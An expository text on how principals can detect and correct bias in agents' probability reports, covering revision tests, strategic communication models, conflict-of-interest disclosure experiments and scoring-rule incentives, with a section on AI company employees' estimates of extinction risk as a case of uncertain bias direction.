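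A principal that finds a stable pattern of bias in an agent's reports can correct for it. Marinovic and colleagues' estimates imply that when a *Business Week* economist forecast growth one point above the public estimate, a reader should have expected growth only about half a point above it.

### Using revisions

A principal may have to wait years for an outcome, but it can examine an agent's revisions in the meantime. Honest probabilities should not move in a predictable direction. If an analyst gives a factory an 80% chance of opening but expects to say 60% next month, she should say 60% now. New evidence may still change her estimate, but the change she expects, on average, should be zero.

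In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) use this principle to test whether someone's probabilities move too much or too little. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the probability p is 50% and zero at certainty. If someone responds correctly to evidence and reports honestly, her expected movement equals the expected reduction in her uncertainty.

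For example, someone watches two tosses of a fair coin and reports the probability that both will land heads.

| Tosses | Reported probabilities | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |

The four results are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875. Her initial uncertainty was 0.25 × 0.75, which is also 0.1875, and none of it remains after the second toss.

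To see why the two quantities match, suppose her probability changes from p to q. The movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

If she is honest and responds correctly to evidence, the average value of q is p, so the right-hand side averages zero. It is positive on average if her probabilities tend to drift back towards 50%, and negative if they tend to drift further away.

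Suppose the factory analyst starts at 50%, and evidence then moves her belief to 80% or 20% with equal probability. Later, everyone learns whether the factory opened. Her total movement should average 0.25.

| Her report after seeing the evidence | Average total movement |
|---|---|
| Honest: 80% or 20% | 0.25 |
| Exaggerated: 95% or 5% | 0.385 |
| Half the honest revision: 65% or 35% | 0.205 |
| No revision: 50% | 0.25 |

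The test detects an analyst who exaggerates her revisions or makes only half of them, but not one who ignores the evidence completely. It also misses one who adds ten points to every report, at least until the outcome is known, because her reports move just as an honest analyst's do.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their probabilities moved about 20% more than they should have. People who revised their forecasts too much on one question tended to do so on others, which suggests a stable habit.

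The habit need not be dishonest. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Augenblick and Rabin also found a slight departure in the other direction in a computer program that predicts baseball games, which has no reputation to protect. A principal can correct for predictable movements without knowing their cause. If an analyst's jumps from 50% to 80% usually fall back to 70%, the principal can treat the next such jump as a move to 70%.

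The test usually needs more than one question. For a question that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin's simplest proof shows that an honest forecaster who responds correctly to evidence has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 5, the equivalent of five full swings between 0% and 100%. They later lower this limit to about 2.07, and their simulations suggest the true figure is nearer 1.31. They also show that a single series of reports can never fail the test by moving too little. For forecasts of a quantity such as economic growth, the test works only if the principal also knows how uncertain the forecaster was, because large swings may be reasonable when the range of possible outcomes is wide.

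### Using actions

People also reveal something about their beliefs by what they do with their own money. Suppose a man selling his house tells buyers that the yearly chance of a flood is 0.1%, but pays $3,000 a year for insurance that would pay him $100,000 after a flood. If he cared only about his average costs, he would buy the policy only if he thought the chance was at least 3%.

Most people buy insurance because they couldn't easily bear a large loss, so the policy is also evidence about his wealth and his attitude to risk. In a standard model of caution, each doubling of a person's wealth is equally valuable to him. Under that model, a man with $1 million would pay the $3,000 if he thought the chance of a flood was at least 2.9%, and a man with only $110,000 would pay it at 1.2%. Both figures are well above what he tells buyers, so the buyers have reason to doubt him, but they can't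 work out his exact belief. If his mortgage lender requires the policy, they can't infer anything about his belief from it.

An investment is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Suppose an adviser can invest 20 units in her own project and will get back 40 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If nothing else depended on her choice, investing would mean she thought success was more likely than not. But if she thinks the chance of success is 40%, she expects to lose only 4 units by investing, so she will still invest if that persuades the board to approve the project and approval is worth 10 units to her. An adviser who doesn't invest may be pessimistic, or she may need the cash or feel that her income already depends too much on the company.

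### When people disagree about the direction of the bias

Some employees of AI companies have publicly estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Their critics and defenders disagree about whether working for these companies gives them a reason to overstate the risk or to understate it.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, over the risk of extinction. In *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe the surge in public attention to the subject that followed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's AI safety research, supported Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that this was a personal estimate rather than a company forecast, and that many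 serious researchers give far lower figures.

Critics think such warnings help the companies, which they say want to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours them over smaller rivals (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, and that some people dismissed Hubinger's post as fear marketing. Others saw the post as a public relations disaster.

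Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later proposed a law that would require risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". Sacks argued that large companies could absorb the fixed costs and that the plan would not work for the many small, specialised models that businesses use. If he is right, an employee who owns shares might gain by making the risk sound higher, so b would be positive.

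Sacks was criticising a proposed law, however, not Hubinger's estimate. The law could also hurt Anthropic, because Amodei suggested letting the government block the training or release of new models. Frightening estimates may put off customers and investors, and Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that AI leaders have become a serious political liability in Washington. According to Fortune (2026), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. This suggests that his job had held him back. For employees in that position, b would be negative.

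Past outcomes can't settle whether someone's estimate of extinction risk is too high or too low, because nobody would be left to check it after an extinction, and survival would be weak evidence against it. If one person puts the risk at 10% and another at 1%, they give survival probabilities of 90% and 99%, so survival would favour the second estimate by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. Revisions could show whether an employee's estimates drift predictably, but not whether they are all too high or too low.

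Coxon's resignation changed his incentives. He left two months before he would have received his Anthropic shares, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing left to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, a rival that might also benefit from public fear, and his post attracted over 100 million views. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he took the risk seriously, but someone might do the same whether they put the risk at 5% or 50%. Former employees are a poor comparison group for current ones, because people who think the risk is high have more reason to leave.

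The actions of those who stay are just as hard to interpret. Hubinger could believe that the risk is above 10% and still stay at Anthropic because he thinks his work reduces it. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, which was probably expensive. But *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company also went ahead with its share sale in November, raising more than $81 billion. Nobody knows whether it would have raised more or less without the warnings.

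Estimates from before the share sale are more useful because they are less likely to have been attempts to promote it, though the speakers may have had other motives. Axios notes that leading figures in AI have given similar warnings for years, and Hinton has put the risk of extinction at 10% to 20%. In an anonymous survey, employees would get no personal attention for their answers and would not have to fear a manager's reaction, but those who owned shares might still expect the published average to affect the share price.

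Suppose an employee reports a probability of 10%, and a reader thinks incentives could have moved the estimate by as much as five percentage points. If the incentives push estimates up, the employee's belief is between 5% and 10%. If they push estimates down, it is between 10% and 15%. A reader who doesn't know the direction has to allow for anything from 5% to 15%, and has no more reason to lower the estimate than to raise it.

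## What changes when agents expect to be corrected

A board that finds its adviser's forecasts were ten percentage points too high can subtract ten points from her next one. Whether this works depends on what she wants. If her colleagues reward her for sounding optimistic, the subtraction makes no difference to her, so she will keep adding ten points and the correction will work. But if she wants the board's estimate to end up ten points above her own, she will raise her forecasts to offset the correction. When she believes 60%, she tells a trusting board 70%. Once the board subtracts ten points, she says 80%, and once it subtracts 20, she says 90%. If the board applies the same corrections to an honest colleague who believes 60% and says so, its estimate will be 50%, and later 40%.

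### What a biased adviser can credibly say

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out where this process ends if lying costs nothing and both sides understand each other's motives. They showed that the informed person reveals only which of several ranges her information falls in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected an error in the proof, but the theorem stands.)

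Suppose the board initially considers every adviser belief between 0 and 1 equally likely, and wants its estimate to be as close as possible to the adviser's belief. The adviser wants the board's estimate to be 0.1 higher than her belief, and the board knows this. She can then credibly send at most two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The board responds with the midpoint of the range she reports, 0.15 or 0.65.

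An adviser who believes exactly 0.3 wants the estimate to be 0.4. The two available estimates, 0.15 and 0.65, are both 0.25 away from that, so she is indifferent between them. If she believes 0.29, she wants 0.39, which is closer to 0.15, so she truthfully says "below". If she believes 0.31, she wants 0.41, which is closer to 0.65, so she truthfully says "above".

Dividing the scale in the middle would not work. The estimates would be 0.25 and 0.75, and an adviser who believed 0.45 would say "above", because she would want 0.55. To keep her honest, the upper range has to be so wide that claiming it when her belief is in the lower range would raise the estimate further than she wants. Each range must be wider than the one below it by four times her bias, or 0.4. Even if the lowest of three ranges had no width, the other two would be 0.4 and 0.8 wide, so three ranges would need a scale at least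 1.2 long, and probabilities only go up to 1.

With two messages, the board's typical error is 0.18, compared with 0.29 if it heard nothing. It can't recover the lost precision by subtracting 0.1, because she would change her report in response. She doesn't benefit either. The board's estimates are right on average, so she never gets the extra 0.1 she wanted, and their imprecision hurts her too. Both would be better off if she could commit to being honest.

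The board would even do better by promising to accept whatever figure she gave, since its estimate would then be at most 0.1 too high. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, cites Dessein's 2002 result that a decision-maker should hand over the decision in this way unless the conflict of interest is large.

A smaller bias allows more detail. If the adviser wanted the estimate to be only 0.01 too high, she could credibly use seven ranges, but the top one would still run from about 0.74 to 1. With a bias of 0.25 or more, nothing she said would be credible.

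People in experiments are more honest than the theory predicts. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports that senders in a laboratory version of the game revealed more than predicted, and that receivers relied on their messages more than predicted. Average earnings were still close to the predictions.

### When lying has a cost

Kartik adds a cost of lying to Crawford and Sobel's model. The cost might come from audits, the work of falsifying figures or a dislike of dishonesty. A payment for accuracy has the same effect. Suppose the adviser receives the quadratic payment with k = 100, and each percentage point added to the board's estimate is worth 0.2 units to her. She adds about ten points to most beliefs, so she reports 70% when she believes 60%. The board expects this, subtracts ten points and arrives at 60%.

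Her exaggeration loses her an expected 1 unit and deceives nobody, but she would do worse by stopping. If she honestly reported 60%, the board would conclude that she believed 50%, so she would save 1 unit and lose 2. The board would make the same mistake about an adviser with no stake who reported 60%, unless it knew that she had no stake.

This decoding fails near the top of the scale, because an adviser who believes 95% can't report 105%. If the board starts out regarding all beliefs as equally likely, every adviser whose belief is above about 84% reports 100%, and the board can only assign them all their average belief of 92%. Kartik proves that some advisers at the top will always be indistinguishable, however large the penalty for lying. A larger penalty makes this group smaller, and with k = 1,000 it would contain only advisers whose beliefs were above about 98%.

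### When motives differ

So far the board has known exactly how much the adviser wants to mislead it. In *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), people differ both in the quality the observer cares about and in how readily they exaggerate it. An observer who sees a high report can't tell how much of it comes from high quality and how much from a willingness to exaggerate. As the stakes rise, reports contain more information about people's willingness to exaggerate and less about their quality.

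Suppose half of a board's advisers have no stake in its estimate, while the other half gain 0.4 units for each percentage point in it. In both groups, half believe 40% and half believe 60%, and all receive the quadratic payment with k = 100. If the board raises its estimate by a full point for each point in a report, interested advisers will report 20 points more than they believe. A report of 60% could then come from a disinterested adviser who believes it or an interested one who believes 40%. The board can subtract the average exaggeration of ten points, but its estimates will then be ten points below what disinterested advisers believe and ten points above what interested ones believe. They would be just as accurate if the board ignored the reports and assumed 50%.

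If the board relies less on the reports, interested advisers have less to gain from exaggerating. In each row of this table, the board also adds or subtracts a fixed amount so that its estimates are right on average.

| Change in the estimate for each point in the report | Points that interested advisers add | Typical error in the estimate, in points | Weight that would best fit those reports |
|---|---|---|---|
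| 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 11.8 | 5.4 | 0.74 |
| 0.68 | 13.6 | 5.6 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 20 | 10.0 | 0.50 |

A board that kept adjusting its weight to fit the latest reports would settle at 0.68. It would do slightly better by committing to 0.59. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) proves that committing to a lower weight is better in general for rules of this kind. Starting from 0.68, a small reduction in the weight barely affects how well the board uses the reports, and it makes the reports more informative.

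The board's commitment is hard to keep. Once advisers have sent reports suited to a weight of 0.59, the board would gain by using 0.74, and advisers who expect this will exaggerate more. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) suggests a way around this when there are several pieces of data about each person. An intermediary combines them into a single score and shows the decision-maker only that score, so the decision-maker can't later give more weight to the data that are easiest to manipulate.

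The example is simplified to four possible reports, so a board that knew all the figures could memorise which adviser sends which. In practice, beliefs and stakes vary over a range, and advisers with different beliefs can send the same report. If all advisers had the same known stake, the board could decode their reports as before, except near the top of the scale.

The board should also care who else sees the forecast. Frankel and Kartik show that adding observers can make a report less informative to those who already see it. If the adviser's forecast also goes to newspapers, and she wants to impress their readers, she has more reason to exaggerate to the board.

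Making exaggeration harder doesn't always reduce it. According to *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (2026), when an evaluation sets someone's wage or credit terms, partly cleaning up a measure that mostly reflects manipulation can increase manipulation. This happens because the market's trust in the measure grows faster than the opportunities to cheat shrink.

### Disclosing the adviser's interests

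If the board in the example knew which advisers had a stake, it could subtract 20 points from those advisers' reports and nothing from the others. Its errors would disappear, and it would no longer penalise honest advisers for other people's exaggeration. This is the best argument for making advisers disclose their interests. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah accept that disclosure would probably work if everyone were fully rational and informed.

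However, even rational people can sometimes communicate less after disclosure. Cowgill cites a 2008 paper by Li and Madarász on how revealing an expert's bias affects what she can credibly say. Suppose there is no penalty for lying, and an adviser is equally likely to want the board's estimate to be 0.1 above or 0.1 below her belief. If she discloses which, she can credibly send only two messages, and the board's typical error is 0.18, as before. If she doesn't, the two possible biases cancel out on average, so the board has no reason to adjust her report. It can accept any figure from 0.1 to 0.9, and she will report the one closest to what she wants. Its estimate will then never be more than 0.1 from her belief, and its typical error will be 0.09. This wouldn't work if the board knew that most advisers wanted higher estimates.

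Disclosure also changes how people behave. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), 147 students, each either an adviser or an estimator, judged the value of coins in six jars, which held $18.16 on average. Advisers examined the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read one adviser's suggestion and earned money for accuracy. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. The others earned more when the estimator guessed high, and in some of these sessions estimators read a note under the suggestion disclosing this. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail.

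| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average amount above the adviser's own private estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, disclosed | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | More than $7 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. To be no worse off, estimators who knew about the conflict would have had to subtract about $4 more from the advice than those who didn't. Cain and colleagues concluded that people don't discount biased advice enough, and that disclosure can leave them worse off.

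Some advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount their advice and tried to make up for it. Others may have done so because they felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further studies of both reasons.

Another of Cain's experiments helps explain why the warnings did so little for estimators. In it, 112 students could win prizes for accurate answers to questions such as the population of the United States. Before answering, they saw a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low, and their answers moved strongly towards it. Telling them that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low, had no significant effect.

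The coin experiment was a hard test for disclosure because advisers couldn't build a reputation with any estimator. They were anonymous, and the experimenter shuffled their reports before each round. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore cautioned that the harm was not a general result, in a passage quoted in Decision Science News' *Honesty, No longer the best policy?*. Later experiments have had mixed results. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that feedback, penalties and professional norms reduced the harm in some of them. But they argue that disclosure does best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor who receives money from a drug company may sincerely believe in the drug, which leaves the patient little idea how much to discount the advice.

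In *Biased Advice* (2010), Robertson repeated and extended the coin study and found that the effect of disclosure depended on how much more the adviser knew. Disclosure could help when the adviser knew only slightly more, but did harm when the adviser knew much more, perhaps because people then lost more by discounting good information. Robertson also found that disclosure could hurt people in most cases where an adviser had a conflict of interest but gave unbiased advice anyway.

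### Advisers who want opposite things

The board could also consult someone with the opposite interest. Suppose a project's supporter and its opponent both believe it has a 60% chance of success. Each receives the quadratic payment with k = 100. For each percentage point added to the board's estimate, the supporter gains 0.2 units and the opponent loses the same amount. If the board averages their reports, each has half the influence of a single adviser, and so exaggerates by five points instead of ten. The supporter reports 65% and the opponent reports 55%, so the average is 60%. The board doesn't need to know how large the stakes are, as long as they are equal.

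If the supporter's stake were three times as large, the supporter would report 75% and the opponent 55%, and the average would be five points too high. If there were no penalty for lying, the supporter would report 100% and the opponent 0%, and the board would learn nothing from the average of 50%.

Opposed advisers are more useful when they can withhold evidence but can't fake it. A single adviser might leave out a failed test. A board that knew she might have test results would be suspicious of her silence, but a less experienced board might not notice the omission. An adviser who opposes the project has a reason to find the failed test and show it to the board. This requires the opponent to have access to the evidence, and the two advisers could still agree to hide something that would embarrass them both.

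Competition for clients can also discourage exaggeration. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reports a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They found that disclosure could still make exaggeration worse, and that it might be unnecessary when advisers had to compete.

An adviser with no stake may be more useful than a warning or an opponent. In Robertson's experiments, disclosure improved people's estimates when they could also consult an unbiased adviser, and having such an adviser affected their accuracy more than anything else. But people were poor judges of when they needed unbiased advice, so if a principal leaves the choice to them, few may ask for it.

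## Why added incentives can make reports harder to interpret

A board that can't find a disinterested adviser may try to offset the incentives of an interested one, by paying her for accuracy or charging her for what she gains from a decision. The case against these counter-incentives has four premises:

1. A counter-incentive depends on assumptions about what the agent values.
2. It gives the agent new ways to gain.
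3. The agent has to understand it.
4. Whoever reads the report must then allow for two incentives instead of one.

If all four hold, the board could end up with a number that is harder to interpret than the biased one it started with.

### What the agent values

The quadratic payment makes honesty optimal for an adviser who cares only about her average payment. Suppose instead that each doubling of the payment is equally valuable to her. She then reports 56% when she believes 60%, and about 70% when she believes 80%. Moving towards 50% lowers her average payment slightly but narrows the gap between her payments after success and failure. Raising k doesn't change her reports, because it multiplies both payments by the same factor.

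Armantier and Treich (2010) prove in *Eliciting Beliefs* that risk-averse agents shift their reports towards 50% under all the usual strictly proper scoring rules. Larger payments can increase or reduce this shift, depending on how people's risk aversion changes with the sums at stake.

The adviser's other income can also affect her report. Suppose she will receive a bonus of 50 units if the project succeeds, whatever she reports. If she cared only about her average payoff, the bonus wouldn't change her forecast. But the cautious adviser already gains from success, so she uses the forecast to insure herself against failure, and reports 48% when she believes 60%. A board that knew about the bonus might assume the bonus had made her too optimistic and lower her figure further.

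Armantier and Treich tested these predictions by asking people for the probabilities of different rolls of two ten-sided dice. Reports were more biased when the payments were larger, and people who would receive a bonus if an event happened gave it a lower probability. People who earned nothing for accuracy gave less biased but noisier answers.

Some people also care about things other than money. Researchers often measure someone's confidence by offering her a choice between a bet on her own performance and a bet on a random device. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters: Controlling for Control* finds that a desire for control biases these choices. Someone who likes to control the result may bet on herself even when she thinks the device offers better odds, so she looks more confident than she is.

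But unpaid reports also require assumptions. A board that treats an adviser's unpaid estimate of 60% as sincere assumes that the adviser had nothing to gain from another number. Better designs can reduce the assumptions needed to interpret paid reports. The study of control had people choose between bets on their own performance in two tasks, so a liking for control favoured neither bet. To correct for risk aversion, Offerman and colleagues proposed in 2009 first asking each person about events with known probabilities. If she says 70% when the chance is 80%, researchers can treat her later reports of 70% as 80%.

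### New ways to gain

Paying people for a forecast can change what they do before they make it. *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2026) describes someone who deliberately gives a wrong answer so that, when she forecasts whether it is right, she can be sure it is wrong.

Suppose a student earns $1 for correctly answering a question with four options. She can rule out one option and thinks the other three are equally likely. A researcher then asks for the probability that her answer is right, and pays her according to a quadratic score with k = $2.

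| Her answer | Expected payment for the answer | Expected payment for the forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the three plausible options | $0.33 | $1.56 | $1.89 |
| The option she has ruled out | $0 | $2.00 | $2.00 |

The quadratic rule pays most to people who are certain of the outcome. Someone forecasting whether her own answer will be correct can be most certain if she deliberately answers wrong. If the forecast payment is scaled down to k = $1, she does better to answer properly. Some experimenters have therefore kept forecast payments small, which also weakens the incentive to forecast carefully.

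A better solution is to pay the student another $2 if her answer is correct. Her expected total rises to $2.56 for a plausible answer and stays at $2.00 for the ruled-out option. This total now always increases with the chance that her answer is right, so she does best by choosing the most likely option and reporting her true confidence.

For some questions, no payment can reward an honest forecast without also affecting the agent's other choices. Suppose a student takes a two-question test, earns money for each correct answer, and forecasts the chance that she will get both right. She has a 50% chance of being right on the first question. On the second, option A is correct if her first answer is right and option B is correct if it is wrong, so the two options are equally likely to be correct. Her chance of getting both questions right is 50% if she chooses A and zero if she chooses B, so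 choosing B lets her make a perfect forecast. A quadratic payment for the forecast would lead her to choose B even if A were slightly more likely to be correct.

Pęski and Stewart prove that, under mild conditions, any payment to people for predicting whether they will reach a fixed score distorts some people's answers. They also show that researchers can safely pay for answers to other questions, such as how many points someone expects to score. Many published experiments have paid for answers to questions that create distortions. In a well-known study of competition by Niederle and Vesterlund, people earned a bonus for guessing their rank in a group of four. Anyone who didn't expect to come first could have tried to earn the bonus by doing badly on purpose and guessing "last".

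The same problem can arise outside the laboratory. A client might ask a builder for the chance of finishing by a certain date, and pay for accuracy. The builder could then give a low chance and work slowly to make the forecast come true.

The adviser can also gain by hedging. Suppose she can buy contracts at $0.50 that pay $1 if the project succeeds, and that each unit of her quadratic payment is worth $1. She believes the chance of success is 60%. If she reports this honestly, she earns $84 after success and $64 after failure. If she reports 50% instead and buys 20 contracts, she earns $85 after success and $65 after failure. She gains $1 either way, so reporting 50% is better whatever her attitude to risk, provided she could still buy more contracts. The same is true if she believes 70%. Her report therefore matches the contract's price, and the board can learn about her belief only from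 her bets. Armantier and Treich's model similarly has a range of beliefs over which the report doesn't change. In their experiment, people who bet more on an event also gave more biased reports of its probability.

An experimenter can prevent this hedging by randomly paying for either the forecast or the bet, so that the forecaster can't use one to offset losses on the other. A board can't randomize payment this way if its adviser bets elsewhere.

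People may not notice these opportunities. In an experiment on a related kind of hedging, the economist Healy and Samantha Stelnicki found that people didn't realise it was possible. But Pęski and Stewart cite a 2010 experiment by Blanco and colleagues in which some people did hedge. An adviser who makes similar forecasts every month has more time to discover a profitable strategy than a student who spends an hour in a laboratory.

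Researchers can also remove distortions by asking more questions. *How to Ask for Belief Statistics Without Distortion?* (2026) shows that a researcher can pay respondents for any summary of their beliefs without distortion by also asking what they would have expected if they had chosen differently. For a question with four options, this means asking about all four. The extra questions give respondents more to understand.

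### Whether people understand the payment

Economists designed the binarized scoring rule, which pays in chances of winning a fixed prize, to work whatever people's attitudes to risk. The prize was $8 in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022). If someone reports a probability of r, her chance of winning is 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't. These are the quadratic payments with k = 1, so her overall chance of winning is highest when she reports her belief. She wins either $8 or nothing, so even a very cautious person should want the highest chance of winning.

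The experimenter can apply the rule by drawing two random numbers between 0 and 1. If the event happens, the participant wins if her report is above the smaller number. If it doesn't, she wins if her report is below the larger number.

This table shows the chances of winning for someone who believes a computer is 80% likely to have chosen a red urn rather than a blue one.

| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
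|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers her overall chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents. But it raises her chance by 15 points if the urn is blue and lowers it by only 5 if the urn is red. That can look like a good trade to someone who forgets that red is four times as likely.

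Danz and colleagues told students the probability that the computer had chosen the red urn, then asked them to report it. Since the students already knew the probability, the researchers counted any other number as a false report. Every student read that honest answers would give them the best chance of winning, but groups of about 60 students received different amounts of further information about the rule.

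| Information about the rule | False reports | False reports when the true figure was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A short description without figures | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| No details | 21.7% | 20.3% |

The students who saw their chances of winning for each report, but had no calculator, gave almost twice as many false reports as those who saw no details. Their false reports were off by 17 percentage points on average and tended to be too close to 50%. One student explained that an answer of 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize anyway. Another group started with no details but learned their chances of winning after each round. The share of their reports that were false rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two.

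Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain these results, because students' attitudes to risk didn't predict who misreported. The calculator helped, so some students probably had trouble combining the two chances. When 162 people chose between pairs of chances like those in the table, without making a forecast, most still failed to choose the best pair.

False reports can change a study's conclusions. Danz's team repeated Niederle and Vesterlund's experiment with the binarized rule. Among people who didn't see the rule's figures, men put their chance of coming first about 15 points higher than women who had performed equally well. Among people who saw them, the gap was about 4 points and could easily have been due to chance.

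Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, found far fewer false reports. They compared the binarized rule with a price list, a series of choices between winning $8 if the event happens and winning it with a stated chance. The stated chance rises from 1% to 100%, and the computer carries out one choice at random. Someone who thinks the event is 60% likely should choose to bet on it until the stated chance passes 60%. The price list requires weaker assumptions because she never has to combine different chances of winning.

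| Easy question | Correct with binarized rule | Correct with price list | Correct with no details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing red from a jar with 12 red marbles out of 20 | 96.6% | 91.7% | 92.1% |
| A coin landing heads | 84.8% | 91.5% | 93.7% |

Healy and Kagel also had people answer in pairs, and they read the pairs' chat messages. Eight of the 61 pairs who used the binarized rule reported a number that differed from a belief they had stated in the chat, compared with 3 of the 61 pairs who used the price list. People who tried out numbers to see their chances of winning mostly did so on questions they couldn't answer. Most wrong answers on harder questions came from confusion.

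Students in Danz's experiment answered by clicking on a slider, which makes it harder to enter an exact number, while students in Healy and Kagel's typed their answers. Healy and Kagel also suspect that Danz's screen showed the true probability in text that was too small and made the payment figures more distracting.

Healy and Kagel's two easy probability questions may also explain part of the difference, because they didn't test true probabilities far from 50%, where Danz's students misreported most. At a true probability of 60%, moving the report to 50% adds 11 percentage points to one chance of winning and takes 9 from the other, which is much less tempting than the trade at 80%.

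Later work has done little to settle the dispute. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, confirmed the bias towards 50%, but they reanalysed the original data, so their result doesn't show that new subjects would behave the same way. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned to test 140 people at a conference but got only eight.

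Online experiments give more reason to doubt complicated payments. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) compared two paid methods, the binarized rule and a relative of the price list, with an unpaid question. Both paid methods led to larger errors than the unpaid question, especially the binarized rule, and both took people more time and effort. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary from the researchers' programme, people who were good with numbers made fewer errors with the relative of the price list but not with the binarized rule. An earlier comparison, *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (2021), found no difference in average accuracy when people knew the true probabilities.

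The binarized rule may still be better than the ordinary quadratic payment. *Replication* (Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh, 2020) supports an earlier finding that it is. But Danz and colleagues found that showing details of the quadratic payment also increased false reports, from 25.6% to 39.2%.

People may not need to understand how a payment works if they believe that honesty will earn them the most. In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, Healy recommends explaining a price list in the opening instructions and leaving it off the screen where people answer. This seems reasonable for a short experiment, but a professional adviser will probably want to know how her pay works, and she will learn from each payment, as the students did from feedback.

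The principal could also ask the simpler question that Danz and colleagues suggest, which is to have people name the more likely outcome and pay them if they are right. If someone believes one outcome is 80% likely, lying lowers her chance of being paid from 80% to 20%. The principal learns only that she thinks that outcome is more than 50% likely, but that may be enough for some decisions.

### When lying brings a benefit

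Apart from the payment, the students in these experiments had nothing to gain from reporting a particular probability. The studies therefore test whether people understand a payment more than whether it can outweigh the temptation to misreport. If an adviser gains goodwill by being optimistic, it may also be false to tell her that honesty will earn her the most.

A few experiments include a competing motive. Gangadharan, Grossman and Xue (2024), in *Belief elicitation under competing motivations*, asked people how often others gave money away. Those who hadn't given said giving was rare, perhaps because this made their own choice look normal. A simple payment for accuracy didn't reduce this bias, but it disappeared under a method that made the payment more prominent.

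This seems to conflict with the finding that students were more honest when they saw fewer details, but the two kinds of information may have different effects. Someone with a reason to lie may need a reminder that lying will cost her money, while a table of chances shows someone with no reason to lie how little she loses by moving her report towards 50%. This explanation is only a guess, because Gangadharan's team didn't make this comparison. The payment may also have made non-donors think harder about a belief they sincerely held.

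Participants in the recognition experiments described earlier had a clearer competing motive. Truth-serum payments greatly reduced their false claims, even though few of them could have understood the formula. The researchers had told them that honest answers would earn them more money, which was true under that formula.

### How much a dislike of lying helps

People may also be honest because they dislike lying. Healy and Kagel tested this with a binarized version of the linear rule, which rewards exaggeration. Someone who knows that 60% of the marbles are red has a 52% chance of winning the prize if she reports 60%, and a 60% chance if she reports 100%. Even so, 89.8% of individuals correctly reported 60%. Of the other six, only two reported 100%. All 30 pairs reported 60%.

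People were almost as honest under a rule that rewards lying as they were under the other rules, so the high rates of honesty under those other rules are weak evidence that they work. People may have been honest because they dislike lying, but many may not have noticed that they could gain from exaggerating, since Healy and Kagel didn't tell them which report was best for them. The correct answer was also the easiest one to give. In one pair, a member who had noticed told the other that entering 100% would raise their chance of winning from 52% to 60%, and the pair entered 100%. A different person who had worked out that 100% was best still agreed to report 30% on another question.

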